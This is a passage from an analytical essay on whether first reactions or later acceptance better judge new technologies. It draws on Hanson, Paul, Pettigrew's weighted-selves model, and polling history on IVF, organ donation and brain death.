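The economist Robin Hanson describes another route to acceptance in his essay *Seduced by Tech*. He thinks people judge an imagined technology abstractly, applying their principles with few exceptions, and are easily persuaded by weak arguments that it would have intolerable moral or social consequences. People also lose little by opposing it at that stage, because most imagined technologies fail and few people have a stake in them. Once a few people try the technology and their neighbours see that it is useful, more people adopt it and stop thinking about the abstract objections, though nobody has answered them. Hanson compares this to seduction, in which attractive details make people put aside their general doubts about a romantic partner or a job.

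According to Hanson, opponents of the first steam trains feared that the smoke, noise and speed would pull out passengers' organs, stop them breathing and blight the crops beside the line. They also feared that trains would weaken moral standards and community ties and blur class distinctions. The opposition soon faded once people had travelled by train, even though Hanson thinks the last three fears seem to have come true. He offers no evidence for that, and many people would welcome the blurring of class distinctions. Still, the example shows that using a technology tests some objections much better than others. Passengers could tell after one journey that the train hadn't injured them, but they couldn't learn what railways were doing to village life by taking more journeys.

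His other main example is the transporter from *Star Trek*, which scans a traveller in one place and builds a new body in another. In surveys of hundreds of ordinary people, between two thirds and four fifths said they would commute by transporter, and their main worry seemed to be getting to work too fast. Of 932 philosophers, only 36.2% thought they would survive the trip, while 31.1% thought they would die and someone else would replace them. The philosopher Mark Walker has put the question to about a thousand students in two ways. Only half think the person who comes out will be them when they imagine being about to step into the machine, but almost all think they are the person who stepped in when they imagine having just stepped out.

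Hanson takes this as evidence that people think more concretely about a trip they have already made. The transporter example also shows how a verdict based on experience can be worthless. Whoever steps out of a transporter will remember stepping in and feel fine whether the original traveller survived or died, so a million satisfied commuters would be no better evidence than one. The survey figures are weaker support for his pattern, because the public was favourable before anybody had used a transporter, and the philosophers answered a question about survival rather than commuting.

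Hanson still doesn't side with Kass. He grants that neglecting abstract concerns can hurt people, but thinks it usually doesn't. He argues that unease about "ems", computer emulations of human brains, would fade if ems existed and people could talk to them, much as unease about trains did. He also mentions peoples who feared that cameras would steal their souls. Nobody has refuted this fear, yet few would say that those who now pose for photographs are making a mistake. So an unanswered objection may not have deserved an answer. However, Hanson's claim that neglecting such concerns is usually harmless is an impression, since he doesn't count the cases, and he acknowledges that a technology's social consequences can take decades to appear and that some never become known.

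### The same bias before and after

Status quo bias, which critics of later acceptance often cite, distorts first reactions just as much, because the status quo before a technology arrives is life without it. The person in the earlier example turned down a robot that was worth having, since its 6 units of help outweighed the 4 units of privacy it took away. They reached the better verdict only when the bias began to favour the robot.

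Now suppose the help is worth 4 and the privacy 6, so the robot does more harm than good. Beforehand, the loss of privacy feels like 12 against a gain of 4, and the person refuses. Afterwards, giving up the robot would feel like a loss of 8 for a gain of 6, so the person keeps it. In both cases someone opposes the robot at first and accepts it later, but the later verdict is better only in the first case. If losses count double, the same reversal will happen with any technology whose benefits are between half and twice as large as its harms. A survey that recorded only the two verdicts would not show whether the robot did more good than harm.

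The other mechanisms aren't symmetrical in this way. Repetition and adaptation to the unavoidable mostly start to make people favour a technology once it has arrived, so they are mainly reasons to doubt later approval. First reactions have their own errors, such as the false alarms Kelly describes and the tendency to overestimate how bad an unwelcome event will feel. Nobody has a common scale for comparing the errors in early and later verdicts, and their sizes surely differ between technologies.

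Some changes of verdict are hard to attribute to status quo bias. People who welcome a technology before it arrives and turn against it once they have it are going against the bias both times, so they have probably either learned something or changed their standards. The small drop in the share of Americans who think the internet has been good for society is a change in that direction. A rise of the same size would have been easier to attribute to the bias.

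## The view that neither verdict is the standard for the other

If living with a technology changes what people care about, their first and later verdicts answer different questions. Someone may reject a technology because it conflicts with their values, live with it for ten years, and then approve of it because it suits the values they have by then. Both verdicts could be correct by the values the person held at the time. People who trust experienced users and people who trust first reactions disagree about which verdict is more accurate, but both assume that the two verdicts answer the same question.

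The philosopher L. A. Paul made this problem well known in a 2014 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes her idea as combining two kinds of change. An epistemically transformative experience teaches people something they couldn't have learned any other way, usually what the experience itself is like. A scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room may know all the physics of colour, but she won't know what red looks like until she leaves. A personally transformative experience changes what someone cares about most. Tasting Vegemite for the first time teaches people how it tastes without changing their aims in life. Having a child, Paul's main example, is supposed to be both epistemically and personally transformative.

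Paul also imagines someone who could become a vampire and hears from people who have become vampires that they love it. In her *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), she answers that this shows only that vampires are happy to be vampires. If becoming a vampire is what makes people want to be one, their happiness gives a human no independent reason to join them. She compares the choice to having a frontal lobotomy. Patients seem content afterwards, she says, but nobody thinks that is a good reason to have one.

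The lobotomy is the less useful comparison because it damages the capacity to judge. Mill would have disqualified the patient as a judge, so the earlier verdict would stand. Paul's problem is harder when the person is as clear-headed after the change as before it. New parents can often explain what they have come to value and why, which also distinguishes their change of heart from an adaptive preference.

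Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised the problem before Paul did, in *Big Decisions* (2006). She compares decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Decision theory tells people to choose what best serves their preferences, which is little help when the choice will replace those preferences. She calls such decisions "core-affecting" and thinks people who make them become, in some sense, different people. In her terms, people who make them knowingly are "opting", while people who change just as much through a series of small steps are "drifting".

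Most people drift into using new technologies. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that many transformations are gradual and cumulative. Someone who bought a smartphone to check train times didn't decide to become unable to sit through a film without it. Nobody asked them about that change in advance, so they may have no first reaction to compare with their later verdict.

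### Weighing past, present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew had spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child when he wrote about choices that could change what a person values. He knew that he might come to value time with a child above time with friends, although he didn't then. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes that people treat their past, present and future selves as members of a group with different values, and choose on the group's behalf.

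The present self's beliefs about what will happen are enough, he argues, because every self wants true beliefs and the present one can take account of what it knows about the others. But the selves have different values, and a future self would have a complaint if the present one consulted only its own. Pettigrew therefore takes a weighted average of their utilities, which are numbers for how strongly each self values an outcome. The value of an option *a* is

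$$V(a)=\sum_{s}P^{a}(s)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{s,i}\,U^{a}_{s,i}$$

where *s* is a way things might turn out, including how the person's values develop, and *P* is the probability the present self gives it if they choose *a*. *U* is the utility that self *i* assigns to that outcome, and *α* is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1.

His main example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She likes some freedom at work, which the police wouldn't give her. But she knows that people's values tend to adjust to their jobs, and that as a police officer she would come to value conformity more. Pettigrew gives her three selves these utilities for each career, assuming that she follows it:

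| Career | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If all three selves count equally, police work is worth (3 + 3 + 10) ÷ 3, or about 5.3. Conservation is worth 5 however she sets the weights, so she should join the police. Now suppose she gives half the weight to her present self and a quarter to each of the others. Police work is then worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.75, so she should choose conservation. Police work is the better choice whenever her future self gets more than two sevenths of the weight, or about 29%. The two calculations differ only in the weights, and none of the three selves has made a mistake.

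Pettigrew thinks rationality hardly ever dictates the weights. He suggests giving more weight to selves closely connected to the present one, for instance by shared memories or values. A past self may also deserve some weight if it made sacrifices that benefit the present self. To show why values matter, he uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's story about a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit land. The socialist signs a document giving the land to the peasants and makes his wife promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to when he is older and more conservative. Parfit thinks she should keep her promise, which suggests that the older man has only limited authority over what the younger one wanted.

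This rule about closeness also limits the influence of fanatics. If police training turned Aneri into a zealot who valued the job at 100, giving that future self a weight of just over 2% would be enough to make her join. Pettigrew answers that a self whose values move so far away should get less weight. That works only if the weight falls about as fast as the utility rises, and he gives no general formula for the weight.

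### Being glad afterwards

Pettigrew's approach also explains why it is a mistake to choose something because one will be glad of it later. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the danger will have passed. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child and be glad she had that one, but if she waits, she will be just as glad that she waited. Being glad later therefore doesn't favor either choice, and her present preference for waiting should count too.

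A survey that finds people glad to have a technology can have the same defect, because they might have been equally glad to be without it if it had never arrived. Pettigrew would compare how highly people value their lives with the technology to how highly they would have valued their lives without it, judging each life by the values they would hold while living it.

That comparison needs a common scale, because averaging utilities without one would be like averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. One proposal sets everybody's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1, but Pettigrew rejects it with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining worse tortures. Each new torture would raise the utility of everything above it, including a lemon ice cream. Pettigrew proposes another way to match the scales, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,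 whether any such proposal succeeds is an open question. The encyclopedia also reports Paul's objection that Pettigrew treats people's future selves as if they were strangers.

The weighted sum can also depend on how specifically the options are described. In one of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a girl called Sophie is worth 2 and not adopting is worth 1. Once the description distinguishes an introverted Sophie from an extroverted one, adoption is worth 0. The parent's later selves would want whichever temperament had seemed more likely and would be dismayed by the other, and the shorter description leaves out that conflict. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe the options in enough detail to cover everything any of the selves will ever care about. This is hard to do for a new technology, because people may not yet know what they will come to care about.

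### Which technologies change people's values

Most new technologies change what happens to people more than they change what people want. A driver who has always wanted emptier roads may oppose a congestion charge because he expects it to achieve nothing, then support it when traffic thins out. A kidney transplant patient wants to live both before and after the operation. IVF may transform a couple who have a child, but so would conceiving naturally, and most people polled about IVF have never used it.

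One way to sort the cases is to imagine giving people an accurate account beforehand of everything that would follow. If they would have approved, their later approval reflects better information. If they would still have objected but approve later, their values have probably changed. The test is hard to carry out, but it shows that a single change of verdict can have both causes. Someone who has grown relaxed about street cameras may have learned that the police seldom misuse the recordings, and may also care less about privacy than before.

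Technologies that alter the mind or the senses are better candidates. Paul discusses a man, blind from birth, who is considering an operation to give him sight. He gets around well without sight, and the operation would probably reduce that skill and change his relationships with his wife and children. *Yes, we can! But should we?* (2026) considers interventions that would deliberately reshape people's experience. Someone who has their anxiety removed, for example, might stop valuing the caution that came with it. The essay rejects an absolute veto for the earlier self, since some people seek such changes. It also rejects giving the later self the final decision, because the change itself may have produced that self's contentment, so the contentment isn't an independent check on the change.

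Chatbots may belong somewhere in between. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking to one temporarily shifts people's priorities towards personal concerns, whereas Paul has more lasting changes in mind.

### Learning from people who have already changed

Even if people can't know what an experience will be like, others can tell them whether it was worth having. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, illustrate this with a free Mystery Closet at a funfair. Thousands of visitors have gone in, and all of them had an experience they had never had before and say they greatly valued it. It would clearly be reasonable to go in without any idea of what is inside. People can also learn from behaviour. They can see that a dog on a beach is enjoying itself even though they don't know what it is like to be a dog. Similar experiences of their own can help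 too, so a childless kindergarten teacher who loves the work has some evidence about parenthood.

People can use mixed reports too. Pettigrew supposes that 10% of parents value parenthood at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. Someone with no other evidence can apply those proportions to their own case, which gives parenthood an expected value of 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8. If staying childless is worth 0, they should narrowly prefer to stay childless. Sarah Moss objects that such averages don't give people knowledge about themselves, because a person may belong to a group whose results are quite different. This worry is serious for technologies because the early users who supply the reports are often unusually keen. But Pettigrew points out that a doctor who relies on the results of a drug trial faces the same difficulty.

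Paul accepts that testimony can predict whether people will be happy, but she replies that someone who chooses on that basis alone hasn't understood the choice, which is about what kind of person to become. In her view, people who choose to become a parent or a vampire should do so because they want to discover that life. They can also reasonably refuse because they prefer to remain as they are, even if experts predict that changing would make them happier. Dougherty and colleagues see nothing inauthentic in using other people's reports, as long as the aim is to satisfy one's own preferences. Pettigrew adds that it makes little sense to decide by the value of discovery alone.

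Testimony seems to solve the problem of not knowing what an experience is like, but not the problem of changing values, because "one's own preferences" could mean those held before the change or those held after it. With more reports from contented vampires, a person could be more certain of becoming contented too, but would still not know how much that contentment should count.

### When a whole society changes

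Aneri may weigh her future self more or less as she likes, since she is the one who will live with the result. A government that does the same is choosing for other people, some of whom won't want to become what it expects. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that governments may nudge citizens towards choices that the citizens themselves would judge good for them. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses a worry, later raised by Paul and Sunstein, that a nudge might pass this test only because it had changed the citizens' values.

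Some people who live with a technology were born after it arrived. Suppose everyone who remembers life before it prefers life without it, and everyone born later prefers life with it. Approval will then rise from zero to 100% through cohort replacement alone. A pollster who counts every living person equally will give more and more weight to the later values without having decided to.

The approval of people who grew up with a technology is weak evidence that their society was right to adopt it, since they might have been just as content without it. Their disapproval is more informative, because they can't be objecting to it merely because it is unfamiliar. They also know what it is like to grow up with it, which their grandparents could only guess.

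A generation that banned a technology forever to protect its own values would be acting like Parfit's Russian, except that he was binding himself and it would be binding people who had never shared its values. Adopting the technology irreversibly would also bind those people. If some places adopt it late or try it reversibly, there will, at least for a while, be people who have lived both with and without it and can be asked about both.

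## What people thought of IVF before and after it became common

IVF is usually cited as a technology that horrified people until they got used to it. According to Reason, politicians and the public reacted to the early research with horror, but "revulsion swiftly gave way to approval" after a healthy baby was born. Henig (2003), in *Pandora's Baby*, writes that people dreaded Louise Brown's birth in 1978 and wondered whether she would be a freak. The American Experience television documentary *Test Tube Babies* also describes many Americans as horrified. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns for limits on human genetic technologies, says instead that the public greeted the birth with "fascination and approval", and that commentators who expect people to get used to cloning are rewriting the history of IVF.

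Both sides of the debate over human cloning use IVF as a precedent. If the public recoiled from IVF at first and later accepted it, unease about cloning might fade in the same way. But if most people liked IVF from the start, we can't use its history to predict how long unease about cloning will last.

### Opinion before the first birth

The main evidence of early hostility is a 1969 Harris poll in which, according to Reason, a majority of Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". Weber's *Test Tube Babies*, a review of Henig's book on the history of IVF, reports that more than half said this about IVF, artificial insemination and surrogate mothers together, and expected them to encourage promiscuity. Neither source gives the question's wording or an exact percentage.

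If Weber's description is right, the poll is weak evidence of what people thought of IVF, because some may have objected only to surrogate mothers or donated sperm. Thinking that something is against God's will is also not quite the same as disapproving of it. For example, in a 1978 Gallup poll, 56% of American Catholics favoured IVF, although their church called it illicit.

It is also unclear what people in 1969 thought IVF was. A University of Cambridge history of embryo images describes a Life magazine cover from that year that showed a fetus in a Petri dish with its umbilical cord and placenta. In IVF, doctors place the embryo in the womb when it has only a few cells. Henig said in a radio interview, Focus 580's *Pandoras Baby*, that "test-tube baby" had once meant a child conceived by artificial insemination, and that many people later took it to mean a baby grown entirely outside the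 womb. Someone who was repelled by that idea in 1969 could have approved of IVF in 1978 without changing their mind.

In 1978, Gallup found 60% in favour of IVF when it asked about a husband and wife. Weber also cites this figure, but attributes it to a repeat of the earlier Harris poll and describes it as support for making IVF available to anyone who wanted it, which would be a clear reversal. Harris polled women about IVF in the same month as Gallup, and only 22% of them thought infertile single women should have access to it.

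Most people may have had no earlier opinion of IVF to reverse. The sociologist Bernard Barber told the Ethics Advisory Board that until news of the impending birth, concern about IVF had been limited to "small and knowledgeable elites". Even the Hastings Center Report, a bioethics journal, had published no articles on human IVF in the eight years since its launch.

Some members of those elites did change their minds. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, said in 1971 that the IVF pioneer Robert Edwards was engaging in a form of infanticide. By 2002, Henig reports, Watson was defending the genetic enhancement of children and asking "Who wants an ugly baby?"

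In 1973, Raymond Vande Wiele, the head of obstetrics at a New York hospital, stopped an early attempt at IVF by destroying the culture in which a colleague had combined a couple's eggs and sperm. He said that the procedure was risky, that the child might have severe defects, that his colleague lacked the skill and that the hospital's committee on human experiments hadn't approved it. The couple sued, and a court awarded the wife $50,000. Ten years later, Vande Wiele became co-director of New York City's first IVF clinic. By then, healthy babies had been born through IVF, and a clinic with trained staff could meet his other objections, so he may have been applying the same standards as in 1973. But he also had a professional interest by then in thinking well of IVF.

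### Two polls in August 1978

Gallup and Harris both polled Americans within two weeks of Louise Brown's birth, and the Ethics Advisory Board reprinted their results. Of Gallup's respondents, 93% had heard about the baby, and 42% of those could correctly explain how doctors had brought about the pregnancy. After interviewers described the procedure to everyone, 60% favoured it, 27% opposed it and 13% had no opinion. (Kiefer's later article on the same poll, *Gallup Brain*, gives 28% opposed.) 53% said they would undergo IVF themselves if they couldn't otherwise have a child.

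Gallup's wording probably raised support for IVF. Interviewers told people that the embryo "grew inside the woman and was born like other babies", which cleared up a common misunderstanding and made the outcome sound normal. The only objection they mentioned was that some people feel the operation is "not natural", and they set this against a married couple's wish for a child they couldn't otherwise have. They didn't mention discarded embryos or the risk of birth defects.

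Harris interviewed 1,501 women and found less support. 52% approved of IVF, 24% disapproved and 24% were unsure. Yet 85% thought it should be available to married couples who couldn't otherwise have children, so many women were willing to let others use a procedure they disapproved of or were unsure about. Far fewer wanted it available to other groups, with 21% supporting access for infertile couples who lived together without being married and 11% for lesbians or homosexuals.

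Even the support for married couples using IVF was conditional. In the same poll, 85% of women wanted IVF available to infertile married couples, but 63% wanted to prohibit it until further testing had shown how it affected birth defects, so at least 48% must have given both answers. Kass had called for a similar moratorium in 1971, though more testing wouldn't have answered all his objections.

Federal funding for IVF research was less popular than the treatment itself. In Harris's polling, women opposed it by 50% to 42%. Gallup's commentary predicted that most Americans would approve of it, but none of the questions in Gallup's tables was about funding.

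Hardly anyone had been exposed to IVF in August 1978, so these verdicts were first reactions. But people already knew that the first baby seemed healthy, and the baby's health had been the most frightening uncertainty. If opinion did swing that summer, information must have changed it, because people had had no time to get used to IVF. The news did much more to ease fears of a deformed child than to resolve religious objections or worries about what might come next.

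Gallup also found that 75% of people who could explain IVF favoured it, against 53% of those who couldn't. In a 1979 report published by HEW, the federal health department, the Ethics Advisory Board concluded from this that knowledge of IVF "led to greater acceptance". But people who could explain IVF were also better educated, and 74% of those with a college education favoured it, compared with 30% of those who had only been to grade school.

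Education could account for about a third of the gap in approval between people who could explain IVF and those who couldn't. This rough estimate assumes that 30% of adults had been to college, 53% had stopped at high school and 17% at grade school, which roughly reproduces Gallup's overall results. If understanding IVF made no difference within each of these groups, approval would still have been about 64% among people who could explain it and 57% among those who couldn't. Understanding may account for the rest of the gap, but people who liked the idea may also have followed the news more closely.

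### Twenty years of polls in Australia

The Australian surveys are better evidence of change because the same company asked about IVF for infertile married couples fourteen times between 1981 and 2001. Approval rose from 77% to 86% overall, but it fell by eight points in the year after the first survey. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that bad publicity about practices such as discarding embryos may have been the reason. Approval averaged 75% in the surveys from July 1982 to January 1997, slightly below the first survey even as IVF spread, and 86% in those from 2000 and 2001.

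The surveys also covered more controversial uses of the technology:

| Question | Year | Approve | Disapprove | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donating spare embryos to other couples | 1982 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Donating spare embryos to other couples | 1993 | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| Surrogacy, payment not mentioned | 1982 | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Commercial surrogacy | 1993 | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Altruistic surrogacy | 1993 | 53% | 36% | 11% |

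Kovacs and colleagues conclude that approval of commercial surrogacy didn't change significantly and that approval of altruistic surrogacy rose. But in 1982 the interviewers described a woman who carries another couple's baby and hands it over, without saying whether she would be paid. Some people may have assumed she would be and others that she wouldn't, so neither comparison is reliable.

The fall in the undecided share is clearer. Approval of embryo donation rose by twenty points, the undecided share fell by twenty, and disapproval did not change. For commercial surrogacy, the undecided share also fell, but disapproval was fifteen points higher than it had been for surrogacy in general. These are only net changes, but they suggest that people can form firmer opinions about a practice as it becomes familiar without becoming more favourable to it.

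American opinion on surrogacy also depended on the circumstances. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Favor Surrogacy, but Not for Convenience, Survey Finds* reported a 1987 poll for Parents magazine in which 15% approved of surrogacy in any circumstances, 43% thought a married woman should use a surrogate only in certain circumstances, and 32% opposed it altogether.

In Australia, opinion changed most on who should have access to donor sperm. Between 1993 and 2000, approval rose from 18% to 38% for single women and from 7% to 31% for lesbian women. Exposure to the technology probably doesn't explain this, because artificial insemination had been around for decades. Approval probably rose because Australians had become more accepting of lesbians and single mothers.

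### American opinion by 2024

In May 2024 Gallup asked 1,024 Americans about IVF. Beliefnet reports that 82% considered it morally acceptable, 10% morally wrong, and the rest had no opinion. Of all the practices Gallup asked about, only birth control was more widely accepted, at 90%. Support for IVF was 22 points higher than in 1978 and opposition was 17 points lower, but some of the rise may come from a change in the question's wording, since someone can find an operation morally acceptable without being in favour of it.

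Direct contact with IVF can't account for most of this support. Genethique's *33% of Americans have used or know someone who has used* describes a 2018 survey by Pew Research Center, in which a third of adults had used fertility treatment or knew someone who had. Even if all of them approved of IVF, they would make up only about two fifths of its supporters in 2024. (The true share may be higher, since people don't always know which of their friends' children doctors helped to conceive.)

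Comparing people who have had such contact with people who haven't would also exaggerate its effect. Contact was more common among people with a bachelor's degree, at 43%, and college-educated Americans were already unusually favourable to IVF in 1978, when the world had only one IVF child.

Approval rose much less among religious people. In 1978, 51% of people who had been to church in the past week favoured IVF, against 65% of those who hadn't. In 2024, 63% of weekly churchgoers found it acceptable, against 91% of people who seldom or never attended services. The gap seems to have doubled, although both groups had lived through the same decades of IVF. The comparison is approximate, because the surveys define the groups differently and fewer Americans now go to church. Healthy children are good evidence against the fear that IVF harms children, but not against the belief that an embryo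 has a right to life.

Fewer people support legal protection for IVF than the 82% who find it acceptable. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) reports that about six in ten adults polled favoured protecting access, including 77% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans.

The Federalist's *New Poll Overlooks Americans’ Ignorance Of IVF To Overstate ‘Majority’ Support* (2024), an opinion piece, responds that pollsters should ask whether most Americans understand IVF. It points out that many adults object to methods that are now standard in clinics. The Ethics Advisory Board concluded nearly the opposite in 1979, that people accept IVF more readily as they learn about it. Both could be right, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Gallup tested whether people knew that doctors fertilise the egg in a laboratory and return the embryo to the womb, which someone can know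 without knowing what happens to the leftover embryos.

### What generational change could explain

Younger Americans were more likely to favour IVF from the start. In Gallup's 1978 poll, 71% of adults under 30 were in favour, compared with 65% of those aged 30 to 49 and 47% of those aged 50 and over. Approval would therefore have risen as younger generations replaced older ones, even if no one had changed their mind.

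To see by how much, suppose that everyone kept their 1978 opinion for the next twenty years, and that people who became adults in the meantime approved at the same rate as the under-30s of 1978. Assume that by 1998 these two groups, both at 71%, made up 62% of adults. People who had been 30 to 49 in 1978 made up another 26%, and those who had been 50 or over made up 12%. Approval in 1998 would then be

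$$0.62 \times 71 + 0.26 \times 65 + 0.12 \times 47 \approx 67$$

per cent, or about seven points higher than in 1978.

The calculation depends on young people keeping their opinions as they age. In the Harris poll, 66% of women who planned to have children approved of IVF, compared with 52% of all women. Some young people may have approved mainly because they thought they might need it. If they became less supportive later, cohort replacement would have added less than seven points.

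On these assumptions, approval could never rise above 71%. Cohort replacement would therefore explain at most half of the 22-point rise between 1978 and 2024. Either many people changed their minds, or later generations were more favourable than young people were in 1978.

The second explanation could be enough by itself. Suppose three quarters of the adults of 2024 had come of age since 1978, and about 69% of the remaining quarter still approved, as in 1978. For the total to reach 82%, about 86% of the younger group would have to approve, which is plausible for people who grew up with IVF. The American polls therefore don't show how many of the people who had doubts in 1978 ever lost them.

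In Australia, some people almost certainly changed their minds. Cohort replacement could account for much of a nine-point rise over twenty years. But it works gradually, adding about a third of a point a year in the American example, so it can't explain an eight-point fall in a single year. It also can't easily explain why approval in 2000 and 2001 was eleven points above the average for 1982 to 1997.

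### Discarded embryos and chosen traits

Opinion about discarding embryos seems to have changed much less than opinion about IVF. In 1978 Harris asked women whether doctors should be allowed to fertilise several eggs, implant one and discard the rest, and 45% were in favour, 40% were against and 14% were unsure. In 2024 Gallup found that 49% of adults thought it morally acceptable to destroy frozen embryos created by IVF, while 43% thought it wrong. The questions and samples differ, but a large minority objected both times. In 2024, 82% found IVF itself acceptable. Added to the 43% who thought destroying embryos wrong, that makes 125%, so at least a quarter of Americans must have held both views.

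Believing that human life deserves respect from fertilisation is compatible with accepting some forms of IVF. At the Ethics Advisory Board's hearings in 1978, some witnesses who held this belief said they might accept IVF if doctors fertilised only one egg at a time or froze the other embryos for later use. Many people have no settled view on whether destroying embryos created during IVF should be illegal. In the AP-NORC poll, four in ten adults neither favoured nor opposed such a law, while a quarter favoured it and about a third opposed it.

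The same issue arises with embryo screening, in which doctors test several embryos and implant only those they select. Screening also raises the question of how far parents should choose their children's traits. In 1978, 69% of the women Harris interviewed said they wouldn't want to pick their baby's characteristics before birth, and 27% said they would. Reason states that the public has since accepted testing embryos for disease and choosing their sex, but cites no poll on either.

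Opponents of IVF in the 1970s predicted that it would lead to practices like these. Henig thinks they had a point, because embryo screening and the other genetic techniques that people now argue about all depend on fertilising eggs in a laboratory. Weber, who has her own reservations about IVF, thinks opponents were wrong to rely on this argument. One healthy baby was enough to make their warnings look exaggerated, and people never properly debated whether IVF was wrong in itself. The warnings were about what might follow over decades, whereas Gallup had asked only whether a doctor should help a husband and wife have a child.

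## How opinion on organ transplants and brain death moved

One healthy baby eased the worst fears about IVF. Organ transplants were harder to judge by their results because people had to decide both whether doctors should move organs from one body to another and whether a person whose brain has died but whose heart still beats is dead. A successful operation shows that a transplant can save the recipient, but not whether the donor was dead.

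For most of history the brain and the heart failed together, because the brain dies without blood, and without the brain a person stops breathing and the heart soon stops too. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) describes how mechanical ventilators broke this link in the mid-twentieth century. Hospitals then had patients who would never wake or breathe for themselves but whose hearts kept beating. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School argued that doctors should treat such patients as dead. Its main reasons were practical. Caring for these patients burdened families and hospitals, and doctors had no generally accepted way to take a living patient off a ventilator.

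The change also helped transplant surgeons. Under the dead donor rule, they may take vital organs only from people who have died, but organs deteriorate quickly once blood stops flowing. If brain death counts as death, surgeons can remove organs while the heart is still pumping blood to them.

### The first heart transplants

On 3 December 1967, in Cape Town, the surgeon Christiaan Barnard transplanted the heart of Denise Darvall, a young woman who had been hit by a car, into Louis Washkansky. Neurosurgeons had found that she could not recover from her brain injury, but South Africa had no law on brain death. According to *Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation*, Barnard's team turned off her ventilator, and a medical examiner pronounced her dead by the traditional criterion, after her heart had shown no electrical activity for five minutes.

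In May 1968 surgeons in Virginia removed the heart of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a brain haemorrhage, about twenty hours after he reached hospital. His family hadn't consented, and they sued for wrongful death. The doctors won in 1972 on the grounds that the state of Tucker's brain meant he was already dead. Clinton notes that no American court had accepted that definition of death before.

Washkansky died after 18 days. Barnard's second patient, Philip Blaiberg, lived for 19 months, and according to *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation*, his return to a fairly normal life did more than anything else to sustain hope in the operation. Most patients did far worse. Masarone, Gravino and colleagues (2025), in *Heart Transplant*, count 166 heart transplants by 64 surgical teams between 1968 and 1970. Surgeons performed more than 100 in the year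 after Barnard's first, and only 40 of those patients lived past the ninth day. At Stanford, where surgeons had spent years practicing on dogs, 35% of the first 20 patients survived a year.

As early as 1968, *Time* magazine reported that three eminent cardiologists wanted a pause of at least three months in heart transplants. Barnard said he would not observe it, and one of his former teachers dismissed the objectors as "self-appointed critics". But by 1970 the American Medical Association was also recommending a moratorium, and most major hospitals gave up the operation. *History of Heart Transplantation* calls the 1970s a "disenchantment period" in which virtually only four centres kept their programmes.

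The field recovered with cyclosporine, which is derived from a soil fungus and makes the immune system less likely to reject a new organ. American regulators approved it in 1983, and one-year survival after a heart transplant rose from below 50% to over 80%. Science News' *50 years ago, a pessimistic view for heart transplants* (2018) reports that more than half of patients now live for at least ten years.

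Surgeons took up the operation eagerly, dropped it when patients died and resumed it when patients survived, as we would expect if experience corrects people's verdicts.

### Willingness to donate in the United States

Public opinion didn't follow the survival figures in the same way. Knutson (1968), in *Body transplants and ethical values*, recorded some true first reactions by questioning 305 public health graduate students before November 1967. Most agreed with how doctors then used bodies and organs and were cautious about changing it. Within a year of the first heart transplant, a Gallup poll found that 70% of Americans were willing in general to become organ donors. Prottas (1983), in *Encouraging Altruism*, cites this poll and two Texas surveys by Cleveland, in which favourable answers rose from 69% in 1969 to 78% in 1974.

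Good outcomes can't easily explain that rise, because anyone who followed heart transplants in the news during those five years would mostly have learned that the patients died. Generational change is also too slow to explain it. At the pace estimated for American opinion on IVF, it would have added less than two of the nine points.

Kidney transplants had better results, which may have improved the reputation of transplants in general. People had also heard more about transplants by 1974, and repetition alone can make an idea more welcome. Or respondents may have treated the question as one about generosity. In surveys of committed donors, about two thirds gave wanting to help others as a reason, and people can want to help even if the operation usually fails. Two surveys in one state aren't enough to separate these explanations, and some of the rise may be chance.

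Support was also much weaker when the questions were concrete. In Los Angeles in 1975, about 77% of people had a favourable attitude to donation, but only about 56% did when the interviewer named a particular organ. Only 36% said they would let doctors remove the kidneys of a dead relative who had never expressed an opinion. That last answer mattered most in practice because hospitals, Prottas found, wouldn't take organs without the family's permission, even if the dead person had signed a donor card.

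General approval kept rising, and 94.9% of American adults supported donation by 2012, according to the *2012 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Behaviors* (2013) from HRSA, a US health agency. *Subgroup differences in public attitudes, preferences and self-reported behaviour* reports that about 80% of people in England supported donation in principle between 2015 and 2022, but only 56% were willing to donate their own organs. Support in principle hardly changed over that period, during which England began to presume that people consent to donation unless they opt out.

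### Denmark and Japan

Denmark resisted brain death longer than any other European country. In 1988 its new Council of Ethics recommended keeping the heartbeat as the test of death. The council would still let surgeons take organs from brain-dead patients, even though it did not consider them dead. *Defining the vital condition for organ donation* explains that the council thought removing the organs would complete the process of dying without causing death. Parliament adopted brain death as a legal criterion anyway in 1990, after a long public argument.

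Nordfalk, Olejaz and colleagues (2016), in *From motivation to acceptability*, describe Danish support for donation in the 1990s as very low. In December 2014 they commissioned a telephone survey of 1,195 adults, reusing a question that the health authorities had asked in 1995, 2001 and 2006. By then 91.9% were positive about donation and transplants, and 2.2% were negative. Only 46% of eligible people agreed to take part, and those who disliked the subject may have been more likely to refuse, so the survey may overstate support.

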